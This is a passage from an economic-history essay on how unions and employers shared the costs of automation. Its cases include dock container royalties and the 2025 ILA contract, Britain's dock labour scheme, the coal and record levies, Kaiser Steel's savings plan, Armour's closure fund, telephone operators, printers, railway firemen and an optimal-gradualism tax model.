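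Employers enforced the rule only intermittently because the National Labor Relations Board obtained injunctions against it. After a Supreme Court decision in 1980, they applied it for several months in 1981, and shippers then complained to the Federal Maritime Commission (U.S. Department of Justice, 1988). The Supreme Court eventually upheld the rule under labour law, but the commission found that it broke shipping law, and the D.C. Circuit (1988) agreed. The current contract still reprints the union's container rules but omits Rules 1 and 2, which specified which containers dockworkers had to pack. It also acknowledges that winning back this work would require pay in line with "the local competition" and no restrictive rules.

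### Lost jobs and lost cargo

The levy and the guarantee paid dockworkers for lost work but did little to slow the loss of jobs. According to Capital & Main, the number of longshoremen in the port of New York and New Jersey fell 90 percent, from 35,000 in the 1950s to 3,500 in recent years, while the port came to handle far more cargo. About 70,000 dockworkers joined the coastwide strike of 1959, compared with 46,000 in 1968. Strike counts are a rough measure of employment, but these are consistent with the 35 percent fall in registered dockers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts in the 1960s.

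It is harder to establish whether they also drove cargo away. The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the East Coast dock strikes* reported in 1984 that 12 shipping lines had left Boston since 1980, and that port managers blamed the cost of paying men they no longer needed. Philadelphia's employers had just won concessions on the guarantee. But New York had the highest guarantee on the coast, 2,080 hours, and was becoming one of the few ports where the biggest ships called. Ships were also getting larger, manufacturing was moving south, and deregulated railways were carrying Asian trade to the Pacific coast. Guaranteed pay probably hurt small ports more than large ones, because the bill for idle men stayed the same when a shipping line left and had to be spread over less cargo.

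The union has acknowledged that the levies can make it lose cargo. In 2015 the union and the employers cut the combined charge from $5.10 a ton to 55 cents on trade between the Caribbean basin and ports in Florida and along the Gulf. They recorded that the full rate affected how well shipping lines using ILA labour could compete on such routes. This is good evidence that the charge mattered where shippers had alternatives, but it does not show how much cargo had already left.

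### The 2024 strike and the present contract

By the time the ILA struck again, from 1 to 3 October 2024, it had moved from taxing technology to restricting it. Its previous contract already banned fully automated terminals and allowed partial automation only with protections for workers, according to S&P Global (2023). The strike ended with a tentative deal on wages and an extension of that contract to 15 January 2025, leaving automation unresolved. The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* reports that President-elect Donald Trump met the union's leaders in December and came out strongly against port automation. Employers therefore faced political pressure as well as the threat of another strike.

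Nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the new contract on 25 February 2025, according to *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos* (Schuler, 2025). The contract runs until 30 September 2030. The top basic wage was $39 an hour before the strike. It has been $54 since October 2026 and will reach $63 in 2029. New workers now start at $30 and need four qualifying years to reach the top rate. The Journal of Commerce (2024) estimated that the raises would cost employers $4.95 billion through 2030.

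The contract bars employers from developing fully automated terminals or using fully automated container-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bars them from using remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, the large quayside cranes that lift containers on and off ships. Both bans last only as long as the contract.

Employers must follow a set procedure before buying other technology. The employer must give written notice of what the technology does, how many people will run it and what new work it will create. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree on terms. If they fail, a committee with equal numbers from the union and USMX has 30 days, after which the dispute goes to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides. The process could take about seven months, plus the hearing. Changes that do not reduce staffing or hours can skip it if both chairs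 of the committee agree.

The union can therefore delay a machine and bargain over its crew, but it has no veto. Its president, Harold Daggett, claimed "full protections against automation", and before the talks the ILA had said it would not accept even semi-automation. The final text is closer to the compromise reported by the Associated Press and Bloomberg, which lets employers introduce technology that does not eliminate jobs. Enforcement is stronger than in most such clauses. The ILA can demand an independent audit of any new system, and an employer that breaks the rules owes $10,000 a day to the local royalty fund. If the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation, the ILA may withhold labour.

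The staffing terms matter most for the cranes that stack containers in the yard. New ones may run by remote control, but an ILA operator must control the movement of containers to and from ships and trucks. A terminal needs at least one operator per crane while it is serving ships and trucks at the same time. When it is serving only ships, local negotiators set the number. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reported that the extra job per crane would also apply to existing cranes. But the signed contract leaves staffing on existing rail-mounted cranes unchanged, so any added jobs there would have to come from local agreements.

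### Productivity and jobs

Employers can point to the cost of the staffing rules. Under New York's 2004-2010 agreement, a container gang had three crane operators for one crane, with one working at a time. Including the foreman, the men on the ship and dock, and the yard truck drivers, an employer hired 16 people to keep 10 at work. The other six had some use, since relief crews let a crane run through breaks, but 60 percent more staff than working positions is a large margin. Employers also want to fit more containers into the same yard, an aim accepted in the contract. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116.

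The case that automation itself would make these ports faster is weaker. California Insider's *Automation Could Make or Break New US Port Strike Agreement* cites industry experts who blame union resistance for inefficiency. It also cites a 2024 Government Accountability Office finding that all ten of the largest US container ports already use some automation, so the union has not blocked it altogether. In an appendix to the contract, the negotiators claim, without giving test results, that operators with cameras, sensors and anti-sway controls can stack containers with gaps of two inches, as precisely as an automated system.

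The union's best evidence is what happened to its members after the container arrived. Labor Notes adds that semi-automated cranes need less labour than conventional ones, even with the extra jobs, and that the new jobs in New Jersey involve maintaining the machines instead of driving them. Growth in trade could hide the loss for a while. The Journal of Commerce estimate was based on hours on these coasts growing by 4.3 percent a year, or 29 percent over six years. With that growth, a port could automate part of its work without laying anyone off, and the people who lost out would be those it never hired. If trade stagnates, current workers will need the staffing rules much more.

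### Britain's registered dockers

Britain went further and guaranteed the job itself. In 1947 the government set up the National Dock Labour Scheme, which covered the largest ports and gave dockworkers half the seats on the local boards that ran it. Casual hiring continued until 1967, when registered dockers won permanent employment. The Adam Smith Institute's *No more docker jobs for life*, a hostile account, explains that if one of the 150 firms in the scheme laid off a registered docker, another had to hire him or he received £25,000. A levy on employers paid for the scheme.

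The register still shrank, from 71,846 men in 1959 to 9,319 in May 1989, according to ministers' answers in Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament. By 1987, 62 percent of the remaining men were over 45. But government papers held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation show ministers noting that the scheme would not "wither of its own accord", because each replacement would have the same rights. The Pacific agreement had avoided this by excluding later entrants from its guarantee.

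The share of Britain's non-fuel traffic that went through scheme ports fell from 92 percent in 1967 to 70 percent in 1987, as ports outside the scheme grew. A transport minister said in Hansard (1987) that it was "impossible to gauge" how much the scheme had contributed, but the government later blamed the scheme when it moved to abolish it. Containers needed deep water and good road and rail links, which favoured newer ports such as Felixstowe over old ones such as London, and the scheme gave shipping lines another reason to choose ports outside it.

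In April 1989 the government announced that it would end the scheme. Dockers went on strike, but the scheme ended on 3 July. Less than three weeks later, 2,288 former registered dockers, a quarter of the total, had lost their jobs or received notice. By January 1992 the number of dockworkers in the former scheme ports had halved. Hansard (1992) records a minister's claim that productivity had risen by 50 to 100 percent in some places. He was defending his government's policy and quoting the best cases, but the speed of the job cuts suggests that the ports had employed many more men than they needed.

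The dockers did better than these figures imply. The economists Zouheir El-Sahli and Richard Upward followed a sample of workers in England and Wales from 1971 to 2011, and summarised the results in *Dockworkers and the introduction of containers in UK shipping* (LSE Business Review, 2017). In 1981, with the guarantee in force, dockers were more likely to have a job than similar unskilled men in other industries. After the guarantee was abolished, they did no worse than those men, though those men fared very badly for several decades. The places where the dockers lived did not recover as well. Districts with major ports had more employment than other districts in 1971, but significantly less by 1991, and they were still behind in 2011.

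## Sharing the gains through levies, funds and savings plans

Outside the docks, American unions that accepted machines usually settled for a share of the money. Coal operators paid a levy on each ton of coal, and record companies paid one on each disc. Kaiser Steel paid out part of what it saved, and the meatpacker Armour contributed a fixed sum. The money proved harder to distribute to the people who had lost work than to collect from employers.

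### Coal: a royalty on every ton

In 1946, after President Truman seized the mines, the United Mine Workers, led by John L. Lewis, negotiated a welfare fund with the government. Operators paid the fund 5 cents for each ton of coal they produced for use or sale. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1973), the royalty rose to 10 cents in 1947, 20 cents in 1948, 30 cents in March 1950 and 40 cents in October 1952. During those years, operators began using the continuous miner, a machine introduced in 1948 that cuts and loads coal in one sequence.

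The 1950 contract became known as the Mechanization Agreement. David (2024) explains in *Mechanization Agreement* that coal was losing customers to oil, and that Lewis had concluded miners could earn more only in a smaller, mechanised industry. The union agreed not to resist machines and claimed a share of the proceeds in return. Its leaders knew that marginal mines would close and that the remaining mines would employ fewer people.

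The number of working miners in the union fell from 400,000 in 1945 to 200,000 in 1955 and 90,000 in the early 1960s, according to Southern Exposure's *The Rise and Fall of the UMW Fund*. In 1970 the country's soft-coal mines had 120,000 production workers and produced only 5 percent less than in their record year, 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the long decline in jobs to both higher productivity and competition from other fuels, so many of these jobs would have disappeared even without the agreement.

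The royalty let miners retire at 60 on $100 a month after 20 years' service and paid for their families' hospital care. By the end of 1955 the fund had provided rehabilitation for 97,000 disabled miners, some of whom had been in bed for years. It then opened ten hospitals in Kentucky, West Virginia and Virginia. *Health Insurance and Hospital Supply* (Figinski and Troland, 2025) finds that the fund's health insurance raised the share of births in hospitals and reduced infant mortality, even where the fund built no hospital.

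Men who lost their jobs did much worse. The fund's income depended on tonnage, which fell during the 1950s, and the royalty stayed at 40 cents a ton until 1971 while consumer prices rose by about half. The trustees responded by cutting benefits. In 1954 they ended monthly cash payments to totally disabled miners, which had been $30 plus $10 for a wife and $10 for each child. From July 1960 a miner's health coverage ended one year after his last regular job with an employer that had signed the contract. About 35,000 miners lost their health cards at once, according to Southern Exposure, and thousands of widows and other dependents lost coverage too. In 1961 the trustees cut the pension to $75 a month, and the next year they put the hospitals up for sale.

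The pension rules also worked against anyone displaced in middle age. A miner needed 20 years' service within the 30 years before he applied. A man who entered the mines at 20 and lost his job to a machine at 45 would have received no pension at 60, despite 25 years underground, because only the 15 years he had worked since he was 30 counted. The trustees relaxed this rule in 1965, but men who had left the industry before February of that year still had to meet it or go back to mining for at least a year.

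Some of these men became eligible again only after a lawsuit. In *Blankenship v. Boyle*, 17,000 miners and widows accused the trustees and the union of mishandling the fund. Tony Boyle, the second union president after Lewis, had kept between $14 million and $75 million of its assets in accounts that paid no interest at a bank the union controlled. A federal judge ruled for the miners in 1971. Under a settlement that took effect in 1973, older men with 20 years' service could draw the standard pension, by then $150 a month, even if they had not worked all 20 within the last 30 years. Those the fund had already turned down also received $1,800, a year's back pension.

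The royalty was hard to collect from small mines, which paid the same 40 cents a ton as mechanised mines but saved less labour. In *Mearns v. Lewis* (1959), the trustees had won $28,083, the royalty on about 70,000 tons, from the owner of one such mine. He argued that union negotiators had told him the contract was only a "formality" and that they would not insist on the full rate. A similar suit against another small firm led to the antitrust case *Mine Workers v. Pennington*, which reached the U.S. Supreme Court. In 1964 the union and the larger operators tried to stop mines from avoiding the royalty by setting a double rate of 80 cents a ton on coal that commercial operators bought from mines that had not paid it.

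### Records: a levy that paid for concerts

Critics of the miners' fund often attacked a musicians' fund as well. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) replied that customers burn coal only once, so mining it does not put miners out of work, whereas a recording can replace live players again and again. On 1 August 1942, the AFM's president, James Petrillo, had banned members from making commercial records. The ban lasted until 11 November 1944, according to the University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942*.

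In February 1943 the union offered to end the ban if companies paid a fee on every record into a fund for unemployed musicians. Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening* calls the proposal novel because the union was asking employers to share responsibility for unemployment caused by a new technology. The companies refused to pay into a fund for musicians they had never employed.

Robert Leiter shows in his history of the union, *Musicians and Petrillo*, that the ban did the record companies little harm at first. They had stockpiled recordings, and wartime shortages of shellac limited how many records they could press anyway. Then Decca signed with the union in September 1943, the shellac quotas rose, and Decca had almost all the new tunes to itself. Columbia and RCA Victor held out for another year. They gave in when their artists began to look elsewhere, a month after Petrillo had refused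 President Roosevelt's request to send his members back to work.

About 600 companies eventually signed. They paid from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to 5 cents on a $2 record, or between 0.7 and 2.5 percent of the price. On more expensive records, they paid a flat 2.5 percent. By the end of 1947, the companies had paid more than $4.5 million.

The levy didn't charge for radio play, the use of records that worried the union most. Radio stations bought only about 1 percent of all records, while homes bought 80 percent and jukeboxes 19 percent. A station could play a disc a thousand times, in hours that a studio band might have filled, and the fund received only the few cents the manufacturer paid when it made the disc. Record prices didn't rise either, so the settlement cost the stations nothing. In 1949 only 301 of more than 2,100 licensed stations employed musicians all year round.

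Between 1947 and 1950 the union spent the money on nearly 19,000 free performances at schools, veterans' hospitals and other institutions. These gave musicians some 450,000 single engagements, which paid about $10 each. The 2,450 musicians with steady jobs at radio stations earned an average of about $4,400 in 1949, so a player who lost such a job would have needed hundreds of these engagements a year to replace the income.

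The union also had no list of the people it was compensating. It divided the first instalment among its local branches at $10.43 for each member in good standing, whether or not they had lost any work. The three largest branches received that amount for their first 5,000 members and $2 for each additional member. A branch with 20,000 members would have received about $82,000, or just over $4 per member, even though network radio and its studio orchestras were concentrated in a few big cities. Each branch then hired its own members for the concerts.

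Local 802 AFM's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016) says that the great majority of recipients made their living outside music, and that many in the big-city branches saw the fund as a way to buy Petrillo votes at union conventions. Local 802, the New York branch, was one of those the formula shortchanged, and Leiter thought many of the complaints about favouritism came from disgruntled members. But a formula based on membership was bound to send money to part-timers. Petrillo himself told a Senate committee that a substantial number of members worked mainly in other occupations, though he did not know what percentage. A pamphlet from the broadcasters' lobby, NAB (1943), says he couldn't give a concrete example of a musician whom radio had displaced.

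Some displaced musicians must have played these concerts, but they got the work because they belonged to the union, not because they had been displaced. The longshoremen's closed register let them direct money to the men who stood to lose, but the musicians' union was open, with many part-time members, and had no equivalent.

In 1947 the Taft-Hartley Act barred employers from paying money to unions except for certain joint benefit funds. According to the Music Performance Trust Fund's own history, this made the musicians' fund illegal in its original form. The AFM stopped recording again for most of 1948 and won a successor fund under an independent trustee. Wolf's *Who Paid for All those Free Concerts…?* quotes the fund's mission of providing free live music "to the public of all backgrounds", which it was still doing in 2023, after 75 years. Its purpose had changed from compensating for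 lost work to supporting live music, which is still worthwhile.

### Kaiser Steel: a share of measured savings

Kaiser Steel broke with the other steelmakers during the 1959 strike and signed its own agreement with the United Steelworkers. A committee of company, union and public members then spent more than two years designing a plan to share the gains from new methods at Kaiser's Fontana, California, plant. Time reported that 74 percent of those voting approved the plan, which took effect on 1 March 1963.

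The baseline was the cost of producing a ton of finished steel in 1961, including labour, materials and supplies. The Monthly Labor Review's *Long Range Sharing Plan for Kaiser Steel Corp. Employees* reprints the rules. Each month the company adjusted that standard for price changes and the level of output, then compared it with actual costs. If *S* is the standard cost per ton, *C* the actual cost and *Q* the tons produced, the workers received:

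0.325 × [(*S* − *C*) × *Q* − *D*] − *R*

The 32.5 percent share matched labour's average share of the plant's costs over ten years. *D* stood for deductions, including part of the cost of new equipment. If Kaiser improved an existing furnace, it could deduct up to a sixtieth of the expense each month, but never more than a third of the saving the improvement produced. It deducted nothing for an entirely new process, so workers shared in the savings from the biggest investments without contributing to their cost. *R* was a reserve that paid for Kaiser's promise to match any wage increases the union won from the major steel companies.

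In the first month the plant saved $962,000, and 3,930 employees received an average of $79, according to Time. A straight 32.5 percent of the savings would have given each just under $80, so the deductions were small at first.

The plan also guaranteed work to people displaced by new machines or methods, once they had been with the company for 26 weekly pay periods, but it did not protect them from a fall in orders. The Pacific dock employers had made the same distinction in 1960 without settling how to apply it, whereas Kaiser had a formula. If a month's output would have taken 1,000,000 hours of labour at 1961 efficiency but actually took 982,700, the plant had saved 17,300 hours. Dividing that by 173, the hours in a working month, gives 100. Kaiser then had to keep up to 100 people in an "employment reserve", doing other work around the plant, before it could lay anyone off. Because the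 formula compared the hours worked with the hours the same output would have taken in 1961, a slump in orders created no places in the reserve. The guarantee could shrink over the years as people on the 1961 payroll left.

Workers who moved to lower-paid jobs because of a new machine received the difference in pay for up to 52 weeks. The company deducted these payments before dividing the savings, so the workforce as a whole bore about a third of the cost.

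The bonuses rose and fell sharply. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1971) gives them as a percentage of standard hourly wages:

| Period | Bonus (percent) |
|---|---|
| First year, including money put in reserve | about 18 |
| 1965 | 5.3 |
| 1967 | 6.6 |
| 1968 | 15.3 |
| 1969 | 18.4 |
| 1970 | 12.3 |
| February 1971 | 0 |

Bonuses fell at first partly because Kaiser put more of its workers' share into a reserve to match raises granted by the big steel companies. Kaiser's workers were in effect paying for raises that other steelworkers got from their employers. In 1967 the parties abolished the reserve and the company took on the whole cost of the raises. Bonuses recovered until 1970, when costs rose quickly and the plant produced less steel.

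About 40 percent of the workforce had been on older incentive schemes that paid individuals or crews for their own output. Kaiser had hoped to phase these out by offering workers a lump sum worth about two years of incentive pay to join the plan. Almost 30 percent of incentive workers switched in the first year, but when the plan's bonuses shrank, they earned less than coworkers who had refused. Grievances multiplied, and the company had to return many workers to a form of individual incentive. The share of workers in the plan fell from nearly 73 percent in 1965 to just over 57 percent in 1970. Workers on the old schemes could see the result of harder work in their pay, while the plantwide bonus could fall because of prices and orders they had no control over.

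The job protection held up better than the bonus. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the employment reserve and the pay differentials reduced resistance to modernisation, particularly among clerical and technical workers, "at very modest cost to the company". The company went from a loss of $5.2 million in 1962 to a profit of $11.3 million in 1963, though one year's profits are weak evidence for any pay plan. Only one other steelmaker, the smaller Alan Wood, set up a similar plan.

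### Armour: a fixed fund for closing plants

Armour had closed nine meatpacking plants by the end of the 1950s and planned to close six more. Smaller rural firms with modern equipment and non-union wages were taking its business, and the large packers were replacing old city plants with automated ones in the countryside. Under a 1959 agreement with two unions, Armour put $500,000 into an automation fund. A committee of four company representatives, four union representatives and a neutral chairman used the fund to retrain workers and transfer them to other Armour plants.

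The fund was small for its task. About 4,700 people were eligible to transfer at the four closures for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives figures, so the fund came to little more than $100 for each of them. Armour paid an average of $2,000 in separation pay to workers who neither transferred nor took a pension, and more than two thirds of displaced workers accepted it. If the same proportion did so at these four plants, separation pay there cost Armour over $6 million, about twelve times the size of the fund.

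Separation pay also discouraged transfers, since a worker who moved gave up the cheque:

| Plant | Eligible to transfer | Transferred permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Worth, 1962 | 800 | 3 |
| Sioux City, 1963 | about 1,040 | 183 |
| Kansas City, 1964 | 1,616 | 182 |
| Omaha, 1968 | 1,230 | 215 |

After Fort Worth, the committee introduced "flowback rights", which let a worker try the new plant for a few months, then change his mind and still collect separation pay and his moving expenses home. Transfers rose, but about five in six workers stayed behind. Many did not want to leave their communities, and Black and other minority workers, who made up 75 percent of Armour's workforce at Kansas City, faced a move to all-white rural areas.

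Retraining was difficult because most of the workers were older and had little schooling, and only about 10 percent had identifiable skills, mainly in maintenance. Each closure also put hundreds of workers with similar backgrounds into the same local labour market at once, so attrition could not help. The committee designed a separate programme for each city and learned to start early. The unions negotiated 90 days' notice of a closure in 1961 and six months' notice in 1967, which gave the committee time to arrange courses and approach local employers.

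The best results came at Omaha, where 1,600 people lost their jobs. About 500 transferred or took pensions, and another 500 moved into the local labour market without claiming unemployment benefit. The other 600 or so did neither. The bureau credited the committee with significantly reducing hardship, although it had no similar closure without a committee for comparison. It also found that many displaced workers remained out of work or took jobs at lower wages. The unions supported the programme but still wanted the closures to stop.

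### What each design pays when machines spread quickly

The four formulas would have produced different results if a technology had arrived faster than anyone expected. In a hypothetical industry that moves 100 million crates a year, machines save $1 a crate and displace 40 workers for every million crates they take over. The union and the employers expect machines to take over another 10 million crates each year, reaching 50 million in the fifth year and displacing 2,000 workers in total. They want to raise $30 million, enough to pay each displaced worker $15,000.

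They could raise $30 million in any of four ways. A levy of 20 cents on each crate moved by machine would raise that amount from the 150 million crates machines are due to handle over the five years. So would a royalty of 6 cents on every crate, whether a worker or a machine moved it, or a 20 percent share of the $150 million in savings. The employers could also pay the $30 million into a fund at the start.

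If machines spread twice as fast, they handle all the crates by the fifth year, having displaced 4,000 people and moved 300 million crates.

| Design | Total paid | Per displaced worker |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on crates moved by machine | $60.0 million | $15,000 |
| Royalty on all crates | $30.0 million | $7,500 |
| Share of savings, at $1 a crate | $60.0 million | $15,000 |
| Share of savings, at 60 cents a crate | $36.0 million | $9,000 |
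| The same, with a new baseline after year three | $21.6 million | $5,400 |
| Fixed fund | $30.0 million | $7,500 |

Only a charge on the machines themselves automatically keeps pace with their use. The Atlantic container royalty worked this way because loose cargo was exempt. The coal royalty applied equally to coal dug by hand and by machine, so in the example it performs no better than the fixed fund. It would do worse if the industry lost customers, as coal did.

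A share of savings can match the levy, but only if the savings per crate hold up and the baseline doesn't change. Hurried installation might cost more than planned, and higher fuel prices could reduce the savings unless the formula adjusted for them, as Kaiser's did. Employers can also reasonably argue for updating the baseline after a few years, because the old methods become a poor guide to what the work would cost now. But if they reset it to the costs of year three, the formula no longer counts any of the savings already made, even though the workers displaced in making them may still be out of work. This design also requires employers to disclose their accounts. Kaiser gave the union monthly figures in confidence and had the calculations audited every year.

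The fixed fund gives employers the most certainty and leaves workers with all the risk that machines will come early. If it pays $15,000 to each person in order of displacement, it runs out midway through the third year, and the last 2,000 people get nothing. The trustees could instead halve every payment, but they would have to know in the first year how fast the machines would spread.

Even the levy raises money too slowly to cover the early claims. In the first year of the fast rollout, 800 people lose their jobs and are due $12 million, but the levy raises only $4 million. The shortfall grows to $12 million by the end of the second year and closes only in the fifth. Employers could lend the fund the difference and recover it from later receipts, much as Kaiser advanced lump sums to workers who gave up their old incentives and recovered the money from later bonuses. Without such a loan,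 the people who lose their jobs first would have to wait for compensation until the machines had generated enough levy revenue.

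## Slowing the rollout to the pace at which workers leave

An automator can bring in machines no faster than workers quit or retire, so that workers don't have to wait for levy money. The cost depends mainly on how quickly workers leave.

### Telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, an operator connected each telephone call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Dial telephones and mechanical switches let callers make local calls without an operator. AT&T provided most American telephone service through its regional companies, and about half of its workers were operators, almost all of them young women.

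AT&T took decades to convert its telephones to dial. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, report that 32 percent of them had dials by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and that the last ones converted in 1978. But in a small or medium-sized city, the whole system usually switched over in a few minutes.

AT&T's delay in mechanizing call switching nationwide had little to do with protecting operators. Inventors had refined mechanical switching by the early 1890s, but for years AT&T found that it cost more and performed worse than operators. The Depression then cut investment, and the Second World War made copper scarce. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, add that switching was tied to nearly every other activity in the business, so AT&T could not change it without changing those activities too.

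Within each city, though, the company could easily have spared its permanent operators by filling every vacancy before the change with a temporary one. A local company needed two or three years to prepare for dial service, because it had to get regulatory approval, install equipment and hand out new telephones and directories. Internal memos put turnover at up to 40 percent a year. At that rate, only 22 percent of the permanent staff would have remained after three years. AT&T expected to need as few as 20 percent of its big-city operators after the change, so it could have converted such a city with very few dismissals of permanent staff and no extra delay.

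Bell companies used temporary operators and transfers to soften many changeovers. But relying on departures works only when turnover is high. At 10 percent a year, 73 percent of the permanent staff would still have been there after three years, and people are slower to quit when other jobs are scarce, as they were in the 1930s. Even when turnover is high, the workers who stay are those with the most to lose. Telephone work was one of the few jobs that offered women a possible career, and the women who stayed were those who wanted one.

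Feigenbaum and Gross measured what happened to the operators. Women are hard to trace from one census to the next because they usually changed their names on marriage, so the two economists used family trees that genealogists had built online. With these, they followed 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They matched each operator to working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood, and compared cities that switched to dial with cities that did not. The sample includes only about one in six operators in those cities, though they reweighted it to make it more representative.

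Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were less likely to still be operators or to be working at all. Some had found other jobs in the telephone industry. Older women were especially likely to have left the workforce, and those who still worked tended to be in lower-paying occupations. Many operators would have stopped working in their twenties anyway, which limited the average effect.

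Younger women who had not yet started work did much better. For this part of the study, Feigenbaum and Gross compared 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent immediately after a switch. The share of young women in work did not fall, because offices hired more secretaries and typists and restaurants hired more staff. Women aged 19 to 22 found jobs that paid about as well, but those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to take lower-paid jobs.

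Protecting incumbents on the docks did much of its harm to outsiders. Here the incumbents were the main losers, so a promise to keep them on would have helped the right people. But the recovery had limits. Operators held only about 2 percent of young women's jobs, and in manufacturing cities and places where the Depression had left demand slack, the losses seem to have outweighed the new work. A company that wanted to spare its workers would have done well not to convert a city during a slump.

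### New York printers

Newspaper printers were in no hurry to leave their skilled, well-paid jobs setting type in hot metal. By the early 1970s, computers could do most of this work from what reporters and editors typed. The printers' union in New York had shown its strength in a strike and lockout that stopped the city's main papers for 114 days in 1962 and 1963. In 1974 its leader, Bertram Powers, signed an eleven-year contract with the New York Times and the Daily News. It let the papers automate typesetting as they wished and guaranteed about 1,800 printers work for life.

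The Times printed its last hot-metal edition in July 1978. Many of its printers moved to pasting up pages from photographic type, until computers took over that work too. Other papers already used the new methods, so the printers' veto was losing its value when they traded it away.

Such a promise is expensive. If a machine removes all the work at once and a constant share of the workers leaves each year, the employer must pay each worker, on average, for a number of years equal to one divided by that share. At 5 percent attrition, that is 20 years' pay per worker, or 36,000 years' pay for 1,800 printers. At the telephone operators' 40 percent, it is two and a half years' pay per worker. The newspapers' real bill was smaller than the formula gives because the printers still had some work to do, more of them retired as the group aged, and publishers paid others to leave early.

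The guarantee also depended on the company staying solvent. The Daily News went bankrupt in 1991 after the death of its owner, Robert Maxwell. Mortimer Zuckerman, who wanted to buy the paper, would not take on the guarantee, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the bankrupt company reject the printers' contract. The printers had given up control of typesetting 18 years earlier and could not take it back. A fund that several employers paid into, like the one on the Pacific docks, would have been safer for them than one firm's promise.

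### Railway firemen

In May 1936, before they had many diesel engines, most American railways signed the Washington Job Protection Agreement with 21 unions. The railways expected mergers and shared stations to eliminate jobs, and the agreement set standard payments for displaced workers. If a worker had to take a lower-paid job, the railway made up the difference for up to five years. A worker who lost his job received 60 percent of his average pay, for six months if he had one year's service and for five years if he had fifteen. The most a railway paid for a lost job was therefore three years' pay, a small fraction of what a lifetime guarantee can cost. But the agreement applied only when two or more railways combined their operations, so a worker who lost his job to a new machine got nothing from it.

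On a steam engine, the fireman fed the fire and watched the boiler. A diesel has neither, but in 1937 the railways agreed to keep a fireman on most diesels. As diesels replaced steam over the next two decades, the rule came to cover almost every train. The railways began a campaign to end it in 1959. The firemen's union replied that a second person keeping watch in the cab prevented accidents.

Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration in August 1963 to prevent a national strike. That November the arbitrators let railways eliminate up to 90 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, but firemen with ten or more years of service kept their jobs until they left or were promoted. Those with two to ten years could also stay, unless the railway offered them comparable work. Railways could dismiss most of those with less than two years, with severance pay. The dispute resumed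 when the award expired in 1966 and ended with a 1972 settlement that let the remaining jobs disappear by attrition.

Settling the future of these jobs took 35 years. The 1937 rule had no end date and covered future firemen as well as those already at work, so for more than two decades the railways hired new men for work that diesel engines had largely eliminated. An attrition agreement in 1937 would have protected the firemen already at work and let the number of jobs shrink while the railways were still replacing their steam engines. By 1963, newcomers with little seniority were losing their jobs because of the delay.

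### Threshing machines

Farmers in southern and eastern England held back from using threshing machines because labourers violently opposed them. Threshing grain by hand with a flail was the labourers' main winter work, and horse-powered machines did it with far fewer people. From August 1830, labourers in Kent and then across the south and east broke hundreds of these machines, burned barns and ricks, and demanded higher wages. They often sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing".

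Many farmers put their machines away, and some dismantled them before the crowds arrived. Magistrates in parts of Norfolk publicly advised them to do so, which angered the government in London. The authorities then hanged 19 people and transported roughly 500 to Australia. Even so, farmers were slow to bring the machines back. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged this the most successful episode of machine-breaking in nineteenth-century Britain.

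The threat worked partly because farmers lost little by giving in. Labour was cheap and plentiful, and a farmer who left labourers idle in winter still helped support them through the local poor-relief tax. The labourers had no contract restricting the machines, so only the farmers' fear and the small savings from machine threshing limited their use. By the middle of the century, steam threshers saved more and labourers had become scarcer in many districts, and the machines spread again.

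### How much delay is worth paying for

All these automators could afford some delay, but the delay may not have been worth its cost. Economists have studied whether delay is worthwhile using models in which a government sets the speed of automation, usually through a temporary tax. The reasons for slowing down differ from model to model, but the taxes are similar in size.

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, divide the economy into "islands", each representing a kind of job. A new technology reaches some islands and gets cheaper every year. It can replace workers there one for one, so their wage falls to the cost of the technology. Each year a fixed share of them move to the other islands, where wages are rising, and in the long run everyone gains. This process is efficient, but there is still a reason to intervene, because for some years the disrupted workers are poorer than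 everyone else and an extra dollar is worth more to them. A tax that makes the technology more expensive raises their wage.

If the tax's effect on other workers' wages is left aside, the best rate is roughly the product of three numbers:

tax rate = (*W* / *M*) × *G* × *E*

*W* is the wage bill of the workers still in the disrupted jobs, and *M* is spending on the technology. *G* measures how much more a dollar is worth to those workers than to the average person, and *E* is the percentage by which their wage falls when use of the technology rises by 1 percent. For example, if *W* equals *M*, *G* is 0.2 and *E* is 0.4, the tax should be 8 percent. Once half the workers have left and spending on the technology has doubled, *W*/*M* falls to a quarter and the tax to 2 percent, if nothing else has changed. The tax falls because it helps fewer and fewer of the workers it was meant for.

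Lehr and Restrepo fit the model to the automation of routine work in the United States, such as clerical and factory jobs. By 2007, the incomes of people who held these jobs in 1985 had grown 16 percent less than those of comparable workers. The model matches that figure if only 2.7 percent of exposed workers move to other work each year. The best tax then starts at 7 to 16 percent, depending on how well workers can save, borrow and share risks, and falls over the following decades. If workers can save, the best policy keeps the technology out for four or five years. This is equivalent to announcing the technology when it arrives and promising to deploy it gradually later, which gives workers time to save and change jobs.

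Without the tax, automation makes the disrupted workers 1 to 3 percent worse off over their lifetimes and everyone else 8 percent better off. The tax improves the disrupted workers' outcome by 2 to 4 percentage points and reduces everyone else's gain by 1 or 2. About 28 percent of workers are on the disrupted islands, so the average effect of the tax could be positive or negative. The case for the tax therefore depends on giving more weight to the workers whom automation harms.

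If the government could send money to exactly the workers the technology had hurt, the best tax on the technology would be zero. A stronger safety net also lowers the best tax. If higher wages persuaded those workers to stay in their jobs, the tax would have to end sooner, and in some versions of the argument the government should later subsidise the technology to encourage them to leave.

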